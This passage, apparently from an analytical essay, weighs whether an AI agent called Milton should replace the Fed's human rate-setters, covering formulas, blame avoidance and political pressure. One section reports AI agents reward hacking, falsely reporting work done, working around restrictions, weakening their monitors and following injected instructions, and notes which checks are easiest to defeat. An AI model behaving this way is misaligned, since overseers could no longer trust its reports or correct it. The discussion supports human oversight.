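| German debt brake | Limits borrowing, with extra room in a slump | Suspended it, then exempted large areas of spending |

The policies that remained unchanged give people help when they need it. The others take something from a group that knows it is losing, such as doctors or pensioners, for a benefit that is spread over all taxpayers or delayed for years.

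Indexing and the deficit law also differ in what they specify. Under indexing, a pensioner knows exactly what to expect next year. The deficit law set a total for the whole government, and people found out only later what they would lose. When a policy sets a total, one bad year can also leave a large amount to recover in the next, as happened under the Medicare formula.

Seven cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, and there are exceptions. Sweden kept its brake even though it imposed a visible loss on pensioners, perhaps because the steps were small and the formula allowed pensions to catch up later. Popular formulas are sometimes overridden too. The 1985 deficit law suspended cost-of-living increases for retired government employees. In 2022 the British government dropped the link between state pensions and wages for a year because the end of pandemic furloughs had inflated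 the wage figures. Keeping the link would have given pensioners an unusually large increase, so the override saved taxpayers money.

In a recession, an interest rate formula cuts the rate, which helps borrowers and people looking for work. When inflation is high, it raises the rate, so families who already pay more for food also pay more for their mortgages. Politicians would probably let the formula run in a recession and want to override it during inflation. Judging by 2021, overriding it then could be a mistake.

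### Whether an AI agent needs a stop switch more

A fixed formula mostly fails when something happens that its designers did not expect. Anyone can calculate what it will do next, so people may see the problem in advance. In 2009, for example, economists could tell that the Taylor rule produced a negative interest rate before anyone tried to set one. An AI agent can fail in this way too, but it can also misbehave in ordinary conditions, when nobody is looking for an emergency.

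AI researchers have long known that AI systems find and exploit loopholes in their tasks, according to NIST, the American government's standards institute. This is called reward hacking. A system rewarded during training for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the work. For example, a rate-setting agent told to compare five forecasts before choosing a rate might run only one and report that it had run five.

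In late 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes tests of how often agents cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that some models cheated very rarely and others in more than half of the runs. OpenAI and Anthropic had the best results, but both companies had disclosed that autumn that their agents had sometimes worked around restrictions. OpenAI described cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch them.

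Gray Swan points out in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that even rare cheating can matter because agents get so many opportunities. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to prepare an interest rate decision, with a 1% chance of cheating at each. If the steps are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Most instances might be harmless shortcuts, but overseers would have to identify the harmful ones.

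An agent that reads news and survey reports could also follow instructions that somebody planted in them, which can't happen with a fixed formula that takes in two official statistics. This attack is called prompt injection. In Gray Swan's tests, it occasionally worked on even the most resistant models when attackers had several tries.

The evidence comes from tests and from general office and software tasks, and nobody has published a comparable test of agents that set interest rates. Results also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats' on tasks* describes a separate measure, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that found considerably more cheating. This is a good reason for human control at present, but it may weaken, because the newest models from the leading companies cheat less. Someone who would trust a formula to set the interest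 rate has more reason to want a way to stop the system if an AI agent replaces the formula.

An override also damages an agent's credibility less than a formula's. An agent that makes a new choice each time is not committed to a rule, so its overseers can make it easy to stop. If its designers had committed it to a policy in advance, as supporters of rules would want, stopping it would have to be harder.

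Stopping Milton would be simple, and much easier than stopping an agent that trades or sends payments thousands of times a day. Milton would set a rate about eight times a year, and the central bank's staff could refuse to put it into effect. Overseers would have more trouble knowing when to stop it.

### Recognising a bad rate decision in time

Some mistakes would be obvious. If Milton raised the rate from 4% to 12% with inflation on target, anyone would stop it. Since a rate change takes a year or more to have its full effect, reversing it within a few weeks would prevent most of the damage, though the increase would still have badly frightened investors.

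A small, persistent error would be much harder to spot. Suppose Milton's forecasts of inflation a year ahead normally miss by about 1 percentage point in either direction, and a fault then makes them half a point too low on average, so Milton keeps interest rates too low. The average of n independent misses varies by about 1/√n points by chance. Overseers would therefore need about 16 independent forecasts before a half-point error was twice what they could expect from chance. At one a year, that would take 16 years. Quarterly forecasts would shorten the wait, but not to four years, because forecasts made close together tend to miss for the same reasons.

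Overseers would therefore have to judge Milton's reasoning before they saw the results. They could rerun its decisions, compare its rate with a simple formula's and check whether it had used the right data. But Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that training may accidentally teach models to hide their behaviour from monitors. Checks that rely on Milton's own account of its work would be the easiest to defeat.

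The central bank could also require human approval for any unusual decision, such as a rate change of more than half a percentage point. That would catch large errors but not small ones, and it would also delay some good decisions. In March 2020 the Fed cut its rate by one and a half percentage points in less than two weeks, and an approval requirement would have done harm unless the overseers had agreed quickly.

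An override improves policy only if the overseers are right often enough when they disagree with the system. Suppose they stop Milton ten times in twenty years, and each justified stop reduces the loss by 3 while each mistaken one increases it by 3. If they are right six times, they reduce the total loss by 6, but if they are right only four times, they increase it by 6. In July 2008, Fed officials would have been right to stop a formula that gave an interest rate of 6.5%. In mid-2021, a panel with the same views as the FOMC would have blocked a rate rise that the country needed. After ten years of leaving the work to Milton, the overseers might also include few people who had ever set an interest rate.

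Stopping Milton is a choice of policy, because some interest rate has to apply the next morning. If the overseers could pick it, a government with influence over them could use the switch to get the rate it wanted. It would be safer for the law to set in advance what happens after a stop. For example, the rate could stay where it was until the next meeting, and the overseers could then extend the stop only by voting again and publishing new reasons. Holding the rate for six weeks would do little harm even if Milton had been right, but holding it for a year could repeat the mistake of 2021. Each extension should therefore need stronger reasons than the last, as the German court required for emergency borrowing.

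## Whose interests human control serves

Many of the people who argue that humans must set interest rates would lose power if a machine did it. Warsh, Cook and Waller vote on the Fed's rate, Yellen used to, and Skingsley, Robinson and Nabiullina have held senior posts at central banks. Critics have long suspected that officials defend their discretion because they enjoy having it. Elected politicians may have their own reasons for keeping the rate-setting committee, and some supporters of automation would profit from it.

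### Friedman's charge against the Fed

Friedman spent decades trying to persuade the Fed to increase the money supply at a steady rate. In *Monetary Policy Structures*, Friedman (1984) told members of Congress that trying to persuade officials had been a mistake. He had assumed that they wanted to serve the public and so would adopt a better policy once they understood it. He now thought economists should assume that officials, like business owners, pursue their own interests. Adam Smith's "invisible hand" leads business owners to serve the public without meaning to, but Friedman thought it worked in reverse in government, leading people who meant to serve the public to serve private interests.

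He asked his audience to imagine that the Fed had taken his advice 20 years earlier and increased the money supply by 3% a year. He was sure the country would have avoided the inflation of those years. But no poll would have ranked the Fed's chairman as the second most important person in the country. The Fed would have been "a modest accounting agency that was carrying out a simple mechanical job", and more people would have noticed that a computer could replace it. The Fed's members therefore had a reason to refuse the rule even if it was good for the country.

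Friedman did not accuse them of lying. He thought anyone could come to believe that what was good for them was good for the country, and he counted himself among those who pursue their own interests. For the same reason, he expected little from appointing better people. Today, Boettke, Salter and Smith similarly argue that these incentive problems are inherent in discretion.

One of Friedman's two examples of officials protecting their position is from 1932, when Congress was pressing the Fed to fight the Depression by buying bonds. George Harrison, head of the New York Fed, left a meeting to have the purchases started that afternoon because he was due to testify the next day. The Fed stopped buying less than two weeks after Congress adjourned.

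In 1975 Congress required the Fed to announce targets for money growth. The Fed weakened the requirement by using several definitions of money and by measuring each new target from wherever the money supply had ended up, a practice called "base drift". Suppose the money supply starts at 100 with a 5% growth target, but reaches 108 instead of 105. A second 5% target measured from 108 allows it to reach 113.4, rather than the 110.25 allowed by the original path.

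These episodes show officials responding to people who could threaten their independence, and keeping their freedom to act. But by the end of 1985, an official who cared nothing for prestige could also have rejected Friedman's rule on the evidence. In the same talk, he used money growth to predict that inflation would be 6% to 8% by the end of 1984. It was about 4% then, and about the same a year later.

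Institutions can also resist change without anyone gaining from it. In their VoxEU column, Danielsson and his colleagues wrote that the technology for using AI in central banks was mostly available, and that "institutional inertia" was perhaps the most important obstacle. They expected cost savings to overcome most objections.

Inertia would slow the adoption of every kind of AI, whereas officials who cared about prestige would welcome tools that help them and resist only those that take away their vote. The Fed has recently told its staff that using AI is "not optional" while keeping AI out of the committee's decisions, which fits the prestige explanation better. However, officials who sincerely believed that people should make the final decision would do the same.

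### Why politicians may want someone to blame

Congress could require the Fed to follow a formula, but it never has. The American economist Edward Kane explained this with what he called the scapegoat theory of the Fed. In *Selecting Monetary Targets in a Changing Financial Environment* (1982), he argued that elected politicians leave the Fed discretion so they can blame it when things go wrong. If they had approved a complete strategy in advance, they would share responsibility for the results. Fed officials accept the arrangement because independence brings them prestige and job satisfaction. Like Friedman, Kane did not think anyone had to plan this consciously.

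The theory explains why politicians often criticise the Fed without changing the law. Hetzel, then an economist at the Richmond Fed, developed it further in *A Congressional Mandate for Monetary Policy* (1986). Builders, farmers and small businesses press Congress for low interest rates, but if legislators ordered low rates by law, they would be responsible for the inflation that followed. By pressuring an independent Fed, they can side with borrowers and still complain about rising prices.

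In the summer of 1982, members of Congress introduced many bills to make the Fed loosen policy. Interest in them soon faded, partly because rates fell but mainly, according to Hetzel, because Democrats decided they would gain more by blaming the Republican administration than by blaming the Fed. Whom it was useful to blame should have mattered less to them if they had mainly wanted better monetary policy.

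Lobby groups also benefit from discretion, because they can try to influence a committee but not Friedman's computer. Kane reproduced advertisements from the early 1980s that urged readers to write to the Fed's chairman, Paul Volcker, about high interest rates.

The scapegoat theory has exceptions. As the Cato Institute pointed out while President Biden was in office, his administration had a good case for blaming the Fed for the inflation that began in 2021 but did not do so. Democrats more often blamed companies for raising prices. Biden had also reappointed the Fed's chair, so criticising the chair's decisions might have drawn attention to the reappointment.

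### When politicians prefer a formula

Politicians sometimes avoid blame by giving up discretion. Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains, politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular decisions than about getting credit for popular ones. They may look for a scapegoat, as Kane described, or adopt an automatic policy so that nobody is seen choosing to impose the losses. Weaver later used this idea to explain why politicians indexed so many benefits to prices.

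Whether legislators prefer a formula depends on who would otherwise make the decision. Suppose a legislator gets 10 points of blame for voting directly for something painful, 5 for having once voted for a formula that causes it, and 2 if an independent agency decides. Without a formula, Congress would have to vote for a pension cut, so a formula reduces the blame from 10 to 5. But the Fed already sets interest rates, so replacing it with a formula would increase the blame from 2 to 5. This would explain why legislators have automated parts of the budget but left interest rates to a committee.

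An AI agent with a vague mandate might suit politicians better than a formula would. They could say they had asked it for stable prices and high employment, and it had malfunctioned. Kane's theory therefore implies that politicians have much less reason to resist an AI agent such as Milton than to resist Friedman's computer.

Central bankers can also use a mechanism to avoid blame. In October 1979 the Fed began to focus more on money growth and less on controlling interest rates directly, and rates rose sharply. Kane quotes Henry Wallich, then a Fed governor, as saying that the change made it politically easier to push rates as high as necessary. Officials who cared only about appearing powerful would have wanted the public to know they had chosen those rates.

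An automatic policy can lose its appeal once it starts to hurt voters. Weaver (2011), in *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs*, found that politicians are most likely to weaken such policies when the losses are large and an election is near. Germany's formula would have raised pensions by 0.46% in 2008, but with an election due the next year, the governing parties suspended part of it and raised pensions by 1.1%. Canada's mechanism survived more easily because it had not required any cuts.

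Politicians may overestimate how much voters will punish them. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance*, notes that voters do not seem to punish governments systematically for cutting welfare, and suggests that politicians respond to the risk they perceive. If so, politicians might become more or less willing to automate policy even if voters behave as before.

### Presidential pressure in 2025 and 2026

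Presidents have less to gain from a scapegoat than members of Congress do. Hetzel pointed out that voters tend to blame the president for a bad economy anyway, so presidents would probably like to control monetary policy directly. President Trump's conduct fits this prediction. NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026) reports that he has called for interest rates of 1% or lower and that inflation was 3.7%.

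The attempt to dismiss Cook in August 2025 was part of this pressure. Cook says the allegations about her mortgages were a pretext and the real reason was her refusal to give in on interest rates, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). In January 2026 the Justice Department served the Fed with subpoenas. In *Statement by Federal Reserve Chair Jerome H. Powell*, Powell (2026) said they threatened him with a criminal indictment over his Senate testimony, which partly concerned the renovation of the Fed's buildings. He believed the real cause was the Fed's refusal to set rates as the president wished. The White House said Trump had not directed the department to issue the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *Trump picks Kevin Warsh to chair Federal Reserve*.

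Replacing Powell with Warsh did not end the pressure. In July 2026 Trump said that he wanted a rate cut but would defer to Warsh (Halaschak, 2026, *Trump says he will defer to Warsh on rate hike*). Later that month the Fed left its rate unchanged, and Trump said that Warsh wanted lower rates but had a "political" board that kept them high, according to *Tổng thống Mỹ Trump vẫn khen Chủ tịch Fed* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Warsh had just implied that he leaned towards higher rates himself, but blaming the board let Trump avoid criticising the chairman he had chosen.

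After the committee raised its rate in September, Trump said that Warsh should have voted against the increase. On 3 December, Trump again called for lower rates and said that Warsh had phoned him that morning. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports that earlier calls between them did not appear in the Fed's published calendars.

These events give supporters of rules a good argument, because neither the threat of prison nor a president's phone call can sway a program. American Banker's *The Federal Reserve hasn't been truly independent for 50 years* concludes from a longer history of political interference that an objective rule should limit or replace the Fed's discretion, to restrain "even the most politicized chair".

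But the people who run the program would still be vulnerable. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court let Cook stay in office while her case continues. The same day, it held that presidents may dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, according to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). If Congress created a new agency to run Milton, the president could probably dismiss its head and appoint someone willing to change the program. Milton's programmers would be safer inside the Fed, though the Court voted only five to four to let Cook stay.

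A president could also pressure the people who supply the data. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official inflation and employment figures, hours after it published weak job numbers. Weaver's 2011 paper describes widespread accusations that Argentina's statistical agency had understated inflation, partly to reduce government payments on inflation-linked bonds. A program that relied on manipulated figures would set the wrong rate even if nobody had changed its code.

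Changing a program such as Milton might even be easier than changing a committee's mind, because it could take one instruction. A president who wants a different interest rate needs the support of at least seven of the FOMC's 12 voters. The governors' long terms are staggered, so it normally takes years to appoint a majority of the board.

That instruction would be easier to hide in some programs than in others. With inflation at 3.7% and no output gap, the Taylor rule gives a rate of 6.55%. To lower that to 1%, someone would have to change the balancing rate in the formula from 2% to −3.55%, which any economist would notice. With an AI agent, a new sentence telling it to pay more attention to growth might be enough, and outsiders could not easily work out how much that sentence had changed the rate.

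So the pressure of 2025 and 2026 strengthens the case for a published formula that is hard to change. It strengthens the case for an AI agent much less, because any president who wanted cheaper borrowing would want to control the agent's instructions. The human committee resisted the pressure in September, but it had cut rates three times in late 2025 while Trump was demanding cuts, and nobody can prove whether the pressure influenced those decisions. With a formula, people could at least compare the rate it required with the rate the Fed set.

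### Who would gain from automation

An AI company that supplied Milton would earn a fee, and it could also tell every bank and government that the Fed trusted its model with the dollar. Its staff might predict the next interest rate better than other people could, which would be extremely valuable to traders. Countries could prohibit trading on these predictions, but they would have to watch the supplier as closely as they now watch central bankers.

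AI companies already have links to the Fed. Saphir and Schneider report in *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution* that every member Warsh chose for his task force on productivity and jobs comes from the technology world. They include the investor Marc Andreessen, the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who now works with Anthropic's internal think tank, and the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma. Warsh had invested in AI companies but sold his holdings under the Fed's ethics rules.

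The task force is studying AI's effects on the economy, not whether AI should set interest rates, and it has no final say over policy. But its members' industry has a financial interest in what the task force concludes. If the Fed acted on Warsh's earlier argument that AI justifies lower interest rates, data centres would become cheaper to finance and AI companies more valuable.

Andreessen told the Fed's San Francisco conference that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by AI's economic impact, according to the Cato Institute. He invests in AI and has reason to predict a boom, so his more modest forecast deserves extra weight.

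Supporters of simple rules have less money at stake, but Friedman's argument about prestige applies to them too. An economist whose formula set the country's interest rate would become more famous than most Fed chairmen. Think tanks that want a smaller government also gain influence when people distrust officials' discretion. Fitzgerald, the technology investor, called for an algorithmic Fed long before the present AI boom. The hope of profiting from the boom therefore cannot have inspired the idea, though it could be a reason to promote it now.

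### How much a motive should count

A person can have a selfish reason to say something true. A doctor who recommends surgery may earn a fee for it, and the patient may still need the operation. So neither Friedman's account of the Fed's motives nor AI companies' profits show whether a machine would set interest rates better or worse than people do.

Motives matter when you have to take someone's word for a claim. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Milton would do worse than the committee, and you ask an official who knows both well. If Milton would do worse, the official will say so 95% of the time. If Milton would do better, an official with a position to protect will say it would do worse 80% of the time, while one with nothing at stake will say so 20% of the time. The table shows how likely you should think it is that Milton would do worse after hearing the official's answer.

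| What the official says | Official with a position to protect | Official with nothing at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Milton would do worse | 54% | 83% |
| Milton would do better | 20% | 6% |

The warning from the official with a stake in the decision hardly changes your estimate, because you would probably have heard it whether or not it was true. If the same official recommended Milton, that would be stronger evidence. The percentages are invented, but the method also works for AI companies, whose praise of automation is weak evidence compared with their doubts about it.

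Many arguments for human control can be judged without trusting the person who makes them. When Yellen said that common rules had prescribed negative interest rates after the financial crisis, anyone with the data could check the calculation. Skingsley's argument about accountability would be just as good or bad if a stranger had made it. But when officials say that their experience lets them sense a danger that a system would miss, outsiders have to take their word for it or examine their record. Officials have an interest in being believed, which is a reason to prefer the record.

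Sincere belief is hard to separate from interest, because Friedman and Kane both thought that interest works by shaping what people sincerely believe. Comparing people who know similar things but have different amounts to lose would be a better test than catching officials in a lie.

The volunteers in the EU budget experiment preferred politicians to an algorithm even though they had no jobs to protect, so the preference does not have to come from a desire for power. But they knew far less than officials do. People's political interests can also affect their answers, as the experiment linking Powell to rival presidents showed.

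Former officials have less to lose and plenty of experience. Every former Fed chair objected to the treatment of Powell after the subpoenas in January 2026, according to EconoFact's *The Risks of Politicizing the Federal Reserve* (2026). This suggests that they still believe in the Fed's independence after leaving office. However, they were defending the Fed against a president rather than a formula, and Kane noted that officials still draw prestige from the Fed after they leave.

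The Fed may also have punished internal dissent. In the 1970s, some economists at the St. Louis Fed argued for steady money growth, which Friedman saw as against the Fed's interest. Kane cited research by Toma and Toma, who found that the timing of budget cuts at the St. Louis and Minneapolis banks was consistent with punishment for publicly criticizing the Fed's views. If the cuts were punishment, outsiders have less reason to trust apparent agreement among officials. But Kane warned that nobody had ruled out other explanations, such as a change in how the Reserve Banks divided their work.

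None of this tests what central bankers believe about automation. In an experiment, researchers could ask some central bankers whether a machine with a given record should set rates at their own bank, and ask others about the same machine at the central bank of a foreign country with a similar economy. If the second group were much more willing to accept the machine, self-interest would be the most likely explanation. If both groups objected equally, job protection would be a less convincing explanation, though they might still be defending their profession.

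Researchers could also show central bankers pairs of past rate decisions, one by a committee and one by a program, without saying which was which. Those who preferred the program's decisions but still wanted people to decide could no longer argue that people choose better rates, though some could give another good reason, such as accountability.
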